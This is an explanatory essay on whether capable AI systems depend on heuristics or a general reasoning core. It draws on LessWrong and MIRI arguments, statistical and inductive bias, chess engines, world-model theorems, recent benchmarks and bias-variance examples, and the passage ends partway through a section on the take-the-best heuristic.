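# Heuristics in Capable AI: Essential Working Parts or Removable Flaws on a General Reasoner?

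## What the dispute is about: heuristics, biases and a general core

A heuristic is a rule that uses a local regularity to get a good answer without the effort of working through the whole problem. People use heuristics all the time, and so do computer programs, such as a chess program that counts a queen as nine pawns. Researchers in psychology, machine learning and AI safety disagree about how much of intelligence consists of such rules. The disagreement matters in practice now that companies build broadly competent AI systems, because resolving it would help predict what those systems will be like when they are much more capable.

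### Two pictures of a capable mind

One view is that intelligence depends mainly on a general core, a compact mechanism for modelling, planning and learning that is used in every domain. Its best-known proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* treats general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, even though evolution never selected anyone for skill at either. The ability therefore presumably comes from something that was never specific to our ancestors' problems. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes a stronger claim. It argues that human intelligence is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation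 a computer can, so people can model any mathematical object. A small working memory is no great obstacle, since people bundle complicated things into simpler ones and reason about the bundles. On this view, human biases are removable flaws that arose from how evolution happened to build the brain, and a better design would drop them and lose nothing.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, another LessWrong post, presents the rival view in a deliberately strong form, while acknowledging that it may be false. On this view, a neural network is a large collection of simple functions learned from training data, such as lookups and small pieces of arithmetic or logic. Each layer contains many of these functions, and later layers use their outputs. The network handles new problems by combining the functions in ways that did not appear in the training data. It has no separate general reasoner,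 so removing the functions would also remove its competence.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. The bag-of-heuristics post allows that language models may carry out some form of search, with heuristics as the components. From the other direction, one reader of the "least forgiving" post agreed that universality is all-or-nothing, but expected it to appear once learned heuristics had gradually become complex and general enough. Both sides can accept that people are able to reason about nearly anything, but they disagree about which mechanisms people use to do it.

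The choice between these views matters a good deal for forecasts about AI. If capability comes from a general core, training that makes a system more capable should also remove its quirks. The result might be an agent whose behaviour follows from one stable goal and accurate reasoning about how to reach it, and forecasters could then predict a great deal from the goal alone. If capability comes from rules of thumb, it should bring quirks with it, possibly strange ones. *Biased AI heuistics*, a short post on the same forum, points out that people understand human biases fairly well and theorists understand idealised agents, but a highly capable AI with unfamiliar heuristics would be neither human nor idealised. It might, for instance, change its views too quickly in response to new evidence in some subjects but not others. One reader replied that heuristics exist because they take little computation,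 so predicting them should also take an outsider little computation. That seems right when the outsider knows the rules, but nobody wrote down the rules in a neural network.

### Heuristics and three senses of bias

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "bias", a word with at least three technical senses. An example from everyday eyesight illustrates these.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), whose article *Judgment under uncertainty* made heuristics a central topic in psychology, pointed out that people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. This rule, or heuristic, has some validity because the more distant objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in haze, which blurs contours, and underestimate them in very clear air. The predictable overestimate in haze is a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm,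 in this case the true distance.

Often the norm is a law of reasoning rather than a measurement. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the odds in favour of "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times higher in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers, apparently because people judged only how much the sketch resembled an engineer. Participants used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but answered 50% when given a sketch that carried no information. Findings like this make biases look like removable flaws, because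 participants had the right method available and a shortcut displaced it.

Statistical bias, by contrast, is the part of a predictor's error that stays the same when someone retrains the predictor on new data or samples it again. Variance is the part that changes from one training sample, or one run, to the next. If many people who learned to judge distance from different scenes look at the same hill in the same fog, their guesses will vary, and the average guess may be too high. The gap between the average and the true distance is the bias, and the spread of the guesses is the variance. This definition of bias doesn't involve reasoning, so even a badly set bathroom scale has a statistical bias.

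The scenes a person has seen fit many rules for judging distance besides sharpness, including absurd ones in which distance depends on the day of the week. Something in the learner must therefore favour some rules over others, and this built-in preference among hypotheses is called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins start from a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which bias is anything, other than fit with the examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another.

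In *Inductive Bias*, MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky (2007), uses an urn of ten balls to show how much this preference affects what a learner infers. Suppose the first three balls drawn are red. A learner who assumes that the urn started with five red and five white balls puts the chance of another red at 2/7. A learner who assumes that a fixed but unknown probability generated the colours puts it at 4/5. The two revise in opposite directions from the same evidence. A learner who treats every ball as an independent event with a known probability never revises, however many balls are drawn. A mind without inductive bias could not learn, so it would stay ignorant. Yudkowsky summarises statistical bias as a systematic direction in errors, and inductive bias as a systematic direction in belief revisions.

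Claims that "bias is good" usually use "bias" in one of these senses while the reader has another in mind. *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, holds that a biased mind that ignores some of the available information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased mind that uses more general-purpose, resource-intensive methods. The bias here is statistical, and some of it can be worth having when it reduces error from variance by more than it adds. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) makes a compatible point about procedure. It classes cognitive biases as departures from an ideal process, such as logic or probability theory, and separates these from errors in the result. Such a departure can make the result more accurate, but only if it suits the setting.

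The same ambiguity runs through *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short post defending the rival picture. In it, the London AI company Conjecture argued that so-called cognitive biases each exploit some regularity of the universe, and that enough of them together made a general intelligence. According to the post, evolution could build in a useful local regularity far more easily than a capacity to reason everything out from first principles, and these tricks accumulated and interlocked. Culture added more, since people use biased intuitions to decide whom to trust and copy, and then learn from those people. The post extends the argument to science, citing Darwin, who worked from similarities between species and a vague sense that the world was very old, without knowing the molecular mechanism. Conjecture concluded that the result does not even approximate perfect reasoning.

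Readers immediately objected to the post's use of the word "biases". One wrote that heuristics are useful while biases are bad by definition, and that the post makes sense only if "heuristics" replaces "biases" throughout. Another said that the heuristic is what a person does and the bias is the resulting deviation from rationality. A mind could plausibly consist of many rules of thumb, but hardly of deviations. This distinction follows the usage in *What's a Bias?*, a 2006 essay by Yudkowsky that treats a bias as an obstacle to obtaining truth. A defender of the post replied that both words describe the same thing from different perspectives.

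The objectors have the stronger argument about wording, but their correction doesn't refute Conjecture's main claim. It makes the claim easier to test, because researchers can remove a rule and see what happens, whereas they can't remove a deviation directly. The post includes no such test, and someone who believes in a general core could accept its whole evolutionary story as an account of how that core arose.

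### What is inside a language model

Much of the newer evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its basic units, called neurons, are simple. Each adds up numbers from other units, weighting some more than others, and passes on a new number. The neurons are arranged in layers, and text passes through the layers in order.

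During pretraining, the first stage of training, an automatic procedure runs the network through an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of weights a little at a time to make the word that came next more probable. Any procedures the network acquires, such as those for grammar or long division, are by-products of getting better at prediction rather than rules written by engineers. Since people wrote most of the text, the network can pick up human habits of judgement along with human knowledge. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring method rates the attempts (human ratings, say, or a check that a piece of code runs correctly), and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This can gradually remove a bad shortcut, but it can also entrench one that happens to score well.

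Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model computes each new word with a fixed number of layers, so a hard problem may not fit into one pass. Writing intermediate steps lets the model use earlier results in later ones, much as a person does with pencil and paper. The same model can therefore answer one question by something like a snap judgement and another by a long written procedure.

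Researchers often use ablation to find out what a part of a network does. They switch off a neuron or a group of neurons, typically by fixing its output at zero or at its average value, then rerun the network on the same tasks and compare the scores. This method has known problems. If another part compensates, the score may barely change even though the ablated part normally contributes to the task. Ablation can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which lowers performance for reasons unrelated to the part's normal function.

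### Three questions inside "load-bearing"

People who defend the rules-of-thumb view call heuristics load-bearing, meaning that removing one lowers performance and nothing else in the system can replace it as efficiently. The metaphor is useful, but it combines three questions that need different evidence.

- Does performance fall when someone removes the heuristic from this system? Ablation can answer that.
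- Could a general method do the same work at similar cost? Here one has to compare different systems, or prove something about the cost.
- Would further training or self-revision in fact replace the heuristic? Training may leave a replaceable shortcut alone for ever if nothing in the score counts against it, so only the history of a changing system can settle the matter.

Chess players learn to keep the king safe, and a club player who gave up the habit would soon lose more games. Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human, long had the same habit as hand-written code. The code added up danger points for attacking pieces, weak squares around the king and possible checks, and subtracted a large number if the opponent had no queen. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20201102-1841* (2020) records a change that labelled each term with its value in Elo, the rating scale for chess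 strength. The queen term was worth about 24 Elo, enough to raise the expected score in an even match to about 53%, and the weak squares were worth about 15. Several other terms were worth roughly half an Elo point each. The same site's entry for a build from that January, *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, says the developers made such estimates for rules in the engine's search from 20,000 games each, with an error of about 3 Elo. If the king-safety tests were of similar size, they could not distinguish the half-point terms from terms worth nothing. Removing parts of the habit did weaken the engine, but some parts contributed far more than others.

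Whether a general method could replace the rule about exposed kings depends on the method. An exposed king matters because it tends to lead to checkmate or lost pieces some moves later, so a program that could search to the end of the game would not need the rule. No computer can search that far from an ordinary middlegame position, so plain search fails with a similar amount of computation. A learned network did better. In February 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped all its hand-written evaluation in favour of neural networks and was up to 27 Elo stronger than the previous version. The release also introduced a redesigned main network and a small second one, so the gain does not measure the removal alone, but the engine plainly managed without the rule. Its developers still went on adding and removing built-in structure. Stockfish 18 gave the network ready-made information about threats, and Stockfish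 19, released in 2026, cut some of that information as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns.

The best evidence on how training affects the habit of attending to king safety comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the network's evaluation of positions from a set of human chess concepts at successive points in its training. They measured king safety with the hand-written score from an older version of Stockfish. Early on, AlphaZero's evaluation mostly tracked material, the count of pieces on each side. King safety became an important predictor only relatively late. Although the program had never seen a human game, further training brought it closer to a human rule of thumb. So even if engineers delete the written rule,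 a network may still arrive at much the same judgement by itself. McGrath and colleagues caution that their method finds correlations, not causes, so AlphaZero's evaluation may track king safety without relying on anything a player would recognise as the habit.

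## The case for a simple general core

The argument for a general core starts from a fact about people. Human brains took roughly their present form long before anyone did physics, yet people have worked out what makes stars burn and have walked on the Moon. Two MIRI essays and a LessWrong post argue from this fact to a single mechanism, and between them they make four claims:

- Learning pushes very different minds towards the same accurate beliefs.
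- A fairly simple structure explains why one mind can succeed in so many domains.
- Human science shows that this structure exists, since evolution never selected anyone for doing science.
- A mind either has the structure or lacks it.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because they don't have to be true together. For example, learning might produce accurate beliefs without any simple structure behind them.

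### Do capable minds converge on the same beliefs?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is like and how to find out, and that training steers a system towards it. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which lower the system's score, and training then adjusts whatever produced them. A faulty way of updating beliefs leads to many wrong predictions, so training corrects that too. Yudkowsky summarises this as "reality hits back". He argues that nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, so he expects an AI's capabilities to generalise further than its values.

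This correction surely happens, but only where a mistake has consequences. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy predicted planetary positions well enough to satisfy most astronomers for about fourteen centuries. Correction also shapes answers more than methods. Two pupils whose teacher marks every sum may both become accurate, one through long multiplication and the other through tricks for particular numbers.

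Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a precise version of the convergence claim. The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, and in each one the agent chooses between at least two actions, each of which leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its tasks are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent counts as competent if its chance of completing any task of up to n sub-goals is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

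Richens and colleagues showed that an observer can work out the environment's probabilities just by setting such an agent tasks and watching what it chooses. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof relies on either-or tasks. Suppose a door opens on some unknown fraction of pushes, and a robot can complete its task in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or press a green button and then have the door open on more than k. A competent robot presses the button that matches the more likely outcome, so it presses green when k is small and red when k is large. If the door opens 70% of the time, the robot switches at about k = 70, so we can estimate how often the door opens by finding the k at which the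 robot switches.

The bound tightens as the agent handles longer tasks or fails less often. For a perfect agent and tasks of 51 sub-goals, the estimate of a fifty-fifty transition is off by at most 0.1. For a one-in-a-hundred transition, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a very competent agent's choices can reveal little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some tasks, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell with task length at about the predicted rate. The guarantee does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, whose choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

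In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and act partly at random. Cifuentes also showed that competence on a smaller set of tasks is enough. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options gets at least half the best possible success rate even though its choices carry no information.

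The theorem supports the idea that general competence requires accurate information about the world, at least in simplified environments. But Richens and colleagues note that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A gigantic table listing a good action for every task and every history would satisfy the theorem without any planning. So would a large collection of narrow rules, if together they led to good enough choices.

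### How simple could the core be?

Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work at all, and why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions. The structure suits low-entropy, highly ordered environments, where only a few of the conceivable arrangements of things occur. He compares it to the common core of arithmetic, which a system's machinery would come to reflect after training on enough sums. He also notes that any algorithm for driving red cars will also drive blue ones. That example is weaker than it looks, because colour makes no difference to driving and even a narrow routine would transfer, whereas astrophysics differs from tracking an antelope in much more than colour.

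A result from 2006 seems to rule out any predictor that is both simple and fully general. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The binary digits of pi look random, but their complexity is low because a short program can print them. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

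The proof starts with any predictor and builds a sequence by always writing the opposite of its next guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. But a program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a brief instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n can't have a complexity much below n. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time and data, so faster computers would not overcome this limit.

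A believer in a general core can reasonably reply that nature doesn't produce sequences designed to defeat a particular predictor. Legg's paper contains examples that support this reply. A program that always guesses 0 will eventually learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however long and random the opening stretch. Another simple program can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block, however complicated the block. Simple predictors can thus cope with very complex sequences of the right kind, and Yudkowsky claims only that the core suits orderly environments. But the core then needs an inductive bias that matches the regularities of our world, and how much information that takes is an empirical question. It might take a page of principles or an enormous number of local facts.

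Legg's theorem does not support the bag of heuristics either, because a predictor can be complex in Legg's sense and still use a single method for everything. Legg constructed one that comes close to the minimum complexity the theorem requires. It runs all programs of length up to n side by side and predicts from one whose output matches the digits so far. This procedure is short and uniform, and nearly all of the predictor's complexity lies in one long built-in number, the count of those programs that produce digits forever. However, the predictor would be hopelessly slow.

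People disagree partly because it is unclear what has to be simple. The code that trains a neural network can be short, while the trained network contains billions of learned weights. If the simple core is the learning method, many people in machine learning would agree that it exists, including admirers of *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton's essay on the success of general methods that exploit more computation. But a simple learning method could produce a network full of heuristics, so the argument for a general core requires a simple structure inside the trained mind. *AGI Ruin* mostly asserts, rather than argues, that such a structure exists.

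### Science without selection for science

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger argues for a simple general core on the grounds that people can do science although evolution never selected them for it. He concedes that human brains "aren't perfectly general", and that a narrow system could probably, in principle, match people in one hard science without the machinery to reason about all the hard sciences. Bensinger predicts that engineers will find general reasoners first, just as evolution did. This claim about which designs are easiest to find is weaker than a claim that only one design can work.

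Bensinger also notes that people can barely multiply modest numbers in their heads and that scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. Bensinger thinks these inefficiencies leave AI plenty of room to do better. But they also raise a doubt about the main argument, because if unaided brains are so bad at the basic operations of science, the ability to do science may not be mostly in the brain.

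A commenter raised the cultural objection under Ruthenis's post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. According to the commenter, the universe was at first as incomprehensible to humans as to other animals, many of which also remember, experiment, form abstractions and pursue goals. Humans differed because language let them pass on what they learned, so each generation started with better concepts and tools. This accumulation was continuous, and no step in it required a new general faculty. The commenter argued that language and culture alone are a simpler explanation than language and culture plus a special algorithm.

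The objection changes what needs explaining, because no individual got from life on the savannah to astrophysics alone. A modern student learns astrophysics in a few years from teachers and books, using numerals, algebra and instruments that other people invented. Evolution plausibly favoured the ability to learn from others, so astrophysics might be an indirect product of that ability.

But culture can't be the whole explanation. A chimpanzee surrounded by books would not learn astrophysics, so human brains must contribute something, even if it is only a talent for language and imitation. Somebody also had to make each discovery before others could copy it. There are so many possible theories and techniques that random trial followed by copying would probably not have produced orbital mechanics. Individuals or groups must have had some way of narrowing the search, which might be a general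 method or many good hunches about where to look.

The cultural objection matters for interpreting language models because developers train them on much of the text that human culture has accumulated. A model that knows astrophysics learned it from that text, so its knowledge is weak evidence of whether it could have worked the subject out itself.

### A planner for any model of the world

Ruthenis replied that culture is useful only to a mind that can take in new concepts and act on them. In the comments on the post, Ruthenis divided general capability into two parts. One is the ability to describe any environment, however abstract. The other is an algorithm that can plan with any such description, which Ruthenis identified with general intelligence proper.

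For example, if you had forgotten how to play noughts and crosses, but could read the rules and think for an hour before playing, you would easily beat a machine that moves at random. You would see from the rules almost at once that the centre square is a good one to take. You might play some games in your head, but you wouldn't begin with random moves and slowly learn from the results. Ruthenis holds that animals mostly learn a concept and its uses together, by trial and error, whereas people can work out how to use a concept they have only just met.

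On this account, a general reasoner quickly derives heuristics such as "take the centre" and then decides when to rely on them. The general-core view therefore predicts a mind that has rules of thumb but can replace them. Someone who forgot the rule about the centre square would play worse for a while and then work it out again, so the rule would not be load-bearing in the full sense of having no easy substitute.

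Ruthenis also argues that generality is close to all-or-nothing, because Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing and a planner that can use any model inherits that property. The commenter replied convincingly that Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which ordinary computers passed decades ago without becoming intelligent. Theorists have also described agents that plan with every computable model of their environment. The best known, AIXI, could not run on any real machine, and practical approximations of it have brought no great leap in performance. Universality is of little use on its own, because people want good answers within a reasonable time, and the ability to give them comes in degrees.

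Ruthenis accepts part of this. A newly formed core might have few resources, and the rest of the mind might seldom use it or might override it with instincts. Such a mind would still work mostly by heuristics, with the core contributing what the post calls "a rounding error". Outsiders would find it very hard to tell this mind from one with no core. The concession makes the claim more believable but much less informative, because a mind could cross a sharp internal threshold while everything observable about it changed gradually.

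### Does one core mean even competence?

If a single mechanism is mainly responsible for a system's performance in every domain, the system's competence should be fairly even across them, which outsiders can check. Once the system has the relevant knowledge, its success should depend on how much reasoning a task takes and not much on the subject. Changing a task without altering its logic should not affect the result. A collection of separate rules would be more likely to have gaps in competence where training supplied no suitable rule.

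In 2023 Ruthenis thought language models lacked a general core. They could solve an equation with a nonsense word as the variable, but perhaps only by putting the word into a stored template, and their more impressive abilities might come from larger templates of the same kind. Ruthenis saw no scientific breakthroughs from them and doubted making them bigger would produce general intelligence.

Mathematical results from 2026 have made that assessment out of date. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results by one internal model in fields that included high-dimensional geometry, group theory, quantum complexity and cryptography. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at the company's prices. In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, and the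 model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average effort behind most of them at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

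This is good evidence for a general core, because nobody had to build a separate system for each field or coach the model through each problem. If such models only fill in templates, the templates must be general enough for research mathematics, and a model with templates that general is hard to distinguish from a general reasoner. The evidence is limited, though, because fields of mathematics share a method of defining terms, deducing consequences and checking each step, and developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model might therefore be a general reasoner within mathematics but much less useful for, say, judging a photograph. It also produced roughly one group of results for every eleven problems it tried. That is remarkable for research problems, but we would learn more about how the model works by comparing its failures with its successes than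 from the total.

Breadth alone doesn't show which mechanism a system uses, because both views predict breadth in a strong enough system. In three hours of thinking, a system can make thousands of small moves, such as testing a special case, recalling a similar lemma or looking for a counterexample. A general planner might choose these moves, or they might come from many learned rules, applied in turn, about what tends to help in each sort of situation. The finished proof would look the same either way. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by giving the system problems that its rules shouldn't cover, but this requires knowing what it was trained on. Otherwise they have to look inside the network.

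There is also evidence of unevenness on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with changed names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each.

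Much of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that failed at random on 3% of its tries would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail, so the scores show that gaps in ability exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

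The pattern of the failures is more informative than their number. These groups of questions are a fair test of the point about red and blue cars, and models often failed it. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a group of four, it most often had trouble with exactly one question and got the other three right on every try. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the group. So the models generally had the skill but failed because of some detail that should not have mattered. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, which suggests that something specific to that question caused the failures, rather than random lapses.

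In about 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the textbook solution to a famous puzzle even though the question differed in a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. The rules-of-thumb view directly predicts these errors. Some smaller models also worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer, which is hard to reconcile with a single reasoner controlling the whole process.

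But about 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and a defender of the general core can reasonably reply that even a sound reasoner will go wrong if it misperceives the scene. The effect of extra reasoning fits this explanation. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its score for consistent success rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Written reasoning seems to be a fairly general tool for problems the model can put into symbols, while much of its vision depends on something else. That is a more limited core than the one in Yudkowsky's argument, with a good deal of specialised machinery around it.

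People are uneven too. Human volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest tasks, and the models were weakest on these. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, though the figures come from partly different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. The case for a general core rests on people as proof that such a core exists. There is therefore little reason to expect an AI with a core to perform more evenly than people do, and uneven performance can't show that an AI lacks a core unless it shows the same about humans.

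## Why a reasoner with limited time and data uses heuristics

Even a mind with a general core would have to make decisions in limited time and from limited evidence. A heuristic may be worth using when time is short, even if it is less accurate than a full analysis. When data are scarce, it may be more accurate than a method that uses all the available information, even with unlimited computing time. Faster computers therefore reduce the need for heuristics that save time, but do little to reduce the need for those that help with scarce data.

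### The cost of working everything out

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s to describe how people decide without the unlimited knowledge and time that economic theory assumed. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) explain that Simon's idea had two parts, the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment around it. A simple rule can do well if it suits the environment. Simon's best-known example is satisficing. A house buyer who satisfices decides in advance what would be good enough, then takes the first house that meets that standard instead of looking for the best one.

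Chess shows why a reasoner often can't find the best option. Suppose every position allows 30 legal moves, which is roughly typical of the middlegame, and a computer examines a billion positions a second. Looking three moves ahead for each player means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, positions, which takes less than a second. Looking five moves ahead takes nearly a week, and ten moves ahead takes about 11 trillion years. Each further move by both players multiplies the work by 900, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about one move further. Programs can safely skip many lines of play, but at best this roughly doubles the depth they reach.

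Todd and Gigerenzer argue that if a limited reasoner tries to keep thinking until further thought is no longer worth the effort, working out when that point has come can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem did. At some point the reasoner has to stop by a rule that it doesn't justify afresh each time.

Simon also made one of the first attempts at a general core, with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. Their General Problem Solver, written in the late 1950s, kept its reasoning method separate from its information about any particular task. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If it couldn't yet take that action, making the action possible became a new goal. In the same way, someone in London who wants to be in Paris might think of taking the train, realise they need a ticket, and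 go to buy one.

The program solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but never became good at anything much harder. For each kind of problem, people had to supply the possible actions and a table showing which actions reduced which differences. In realistic problems, the possibilities multiplied too fast for the general method to search.

From 1965, Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and colleagues at Stanford developed DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from the masses of its fragments. A huge number of structures can fit a chemical formula, and DENDRAL coped because chemists had given it rules that eliminated most of them early. Feigenbaum concluded that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject, rather than its method of reasoning. He called this the knowledge principle.

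The principle held up well for narrow programs. But the expert systems that followed DENDRAL usually failed outside their specialities, and people had to write and maintain their rules by hand. Knowledge also includes facts, such as the masses of atoms, that any general reasoner would need too. The principle therefore supports the rules-of-thumb view only to the extent that the knowledge helps a program decide where to look and what to ignore, as much of DENDRAL's knowledge did.

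### Stored answers and fresh plans

A machine learning system can search for a good action each time it needs one, or training can store a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, in the weights of a network. Commuters have a similar choice. A commuter who plans a new route each morning can easily adapt to a closed road, but has to think about it every day. Driving by habit takes hardly any thought, but the commuter may drive to the old office after the company moves.

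Whether to plan each decision or train a policy depends largely on how often the system will use the policy. If planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a stored policy takes one unit per decision and a million units to train, the policy uses less computation in total after about a thousand decisions. A widely used AI system makes far more decisions than that.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that full generality takes too many resources to be the normal form of advanced AI. A fully general agent would have a separate world model, goal and planner, so that it could pursue any goal equally well. A stored policy needs fewer resources, partly because it can leave out whatever never affected its reward and partly because it exploits patterns that recur in its task. However, a policy that is excellent for one goal may be very bad for another. Millidge expects AI systems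 to fall at different points between these extremes, depending on how steeply the required resources rise with generality.

Millidge also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner outperforms any other when we average over all possible problems. That is weak support, because the average includes worlds with no regularities, which an AI doesn't need to handle. The argument from limited time and data is stronger, but it allows a system to use both planning and habit. The commuter can drive by habit on most days and plan when there is a sign about roadworks. A system that did the same would contain a general planner as well as many heuristics, and would get worse if it lost either.

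### Why less information can mean less error

So far the heuristic has been a low-effort substitute for a better method. The statistical argument is more surprising because it shows how a crude method can give better answers than a sophisticated one. It depends on splitting a predictor's error into parts.

Suppose a commuter wants to predict how long tomorrow's bus journey will take. Let f be the true average time for the route and y the time that tomorrow's journey actually takes, so that y = f + ε, where ε is chance variation with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The commuter's prediction, g, depends on which past journeys the commuter happened to record. If many people recorded different journeys and all used the same method, their predictions would have some average, ḡ. We can then write the error as

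y − g = (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g) + ε.

Now square both sides and average over all the possible records and all the possible journeys tomorrow. The products of different terms vanish, because f − ḡ is a fixed number, ḡ − g averages to zero by definition, and ε averages to zero whatever the commuter recorded. This leaves

E[(y − g)²] = (f − ḡ)² + E[(g − ḡ)²] + σ²,

or squared bias plus variance plus noise. Nobody can reduce the noise, so the choice between methods depends on the first two terms. Researchers now use the same formula to measure how consistent the errors of language models are.

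For example, suppose two bus routes take 28 and 32 minutes on average, and journeys on both vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so σ² is 36. A crude rule predicts the average of all recorded journeys for both routes, while a more flexible rule predicts each route's own average. The crude rule is off by 2 minutes on average, which gives a squared bias of 4, but it averages twice as many journeys, so its predictions have half the variance.

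| Recorded journeys per route | Squared error of one joint average | Squared error of separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 + 9 + 36 = 49 | 0 + 18 + 36 = 54 |
| 18 | 4 + 1 + 36 = 41 | 0 + 2 + 36 = 38 |

With two journeys per route, the commuter does better by ignoring which bus is which. With eighteen, it pays to keep the routes apart.

*Homo Heuristicus* gives a similar example with London's daily temperatures over a year. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best. This is why they prefer a collection of specialised heuristics to a single general-purpose tool with many adjustable parameters.

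That preference goes further than the mathematics supports. Modern neural networks have billions of parameters and often predict very well, partly because the way they learn favours some patterns over others. The formula still applies to them, but counting parameters is a poor way to estimate their variance. A learner needs some inductive bias to keep variance down, but this could come from a general preference for simple patterns or from a set of special rules.

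### Predicting from one good reason

The best-known evidence that crude rules can outperform more complex ones on real data concerns a heuristic called take-the-best. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) illustrate it in *One-Reason Decision Making* with the task of guessing which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. The guesser has six yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has rent control. Take-the-best ranks these cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the right city when the two cities differ on it. The guesser goes down the list to the first cue on which the cities differ and chooses by that cue alone.

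Rent control is the first cue, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so the heuristic correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. Los Angeles and New York match on the first five cues, and the sixth, public housing, correctly favours Los Angeles. Between Chicago and New York, the heuristic picks New York because it had rent control, but Chicago had more homelessness. It would make the same mistake however many other cues favoured Chicago.

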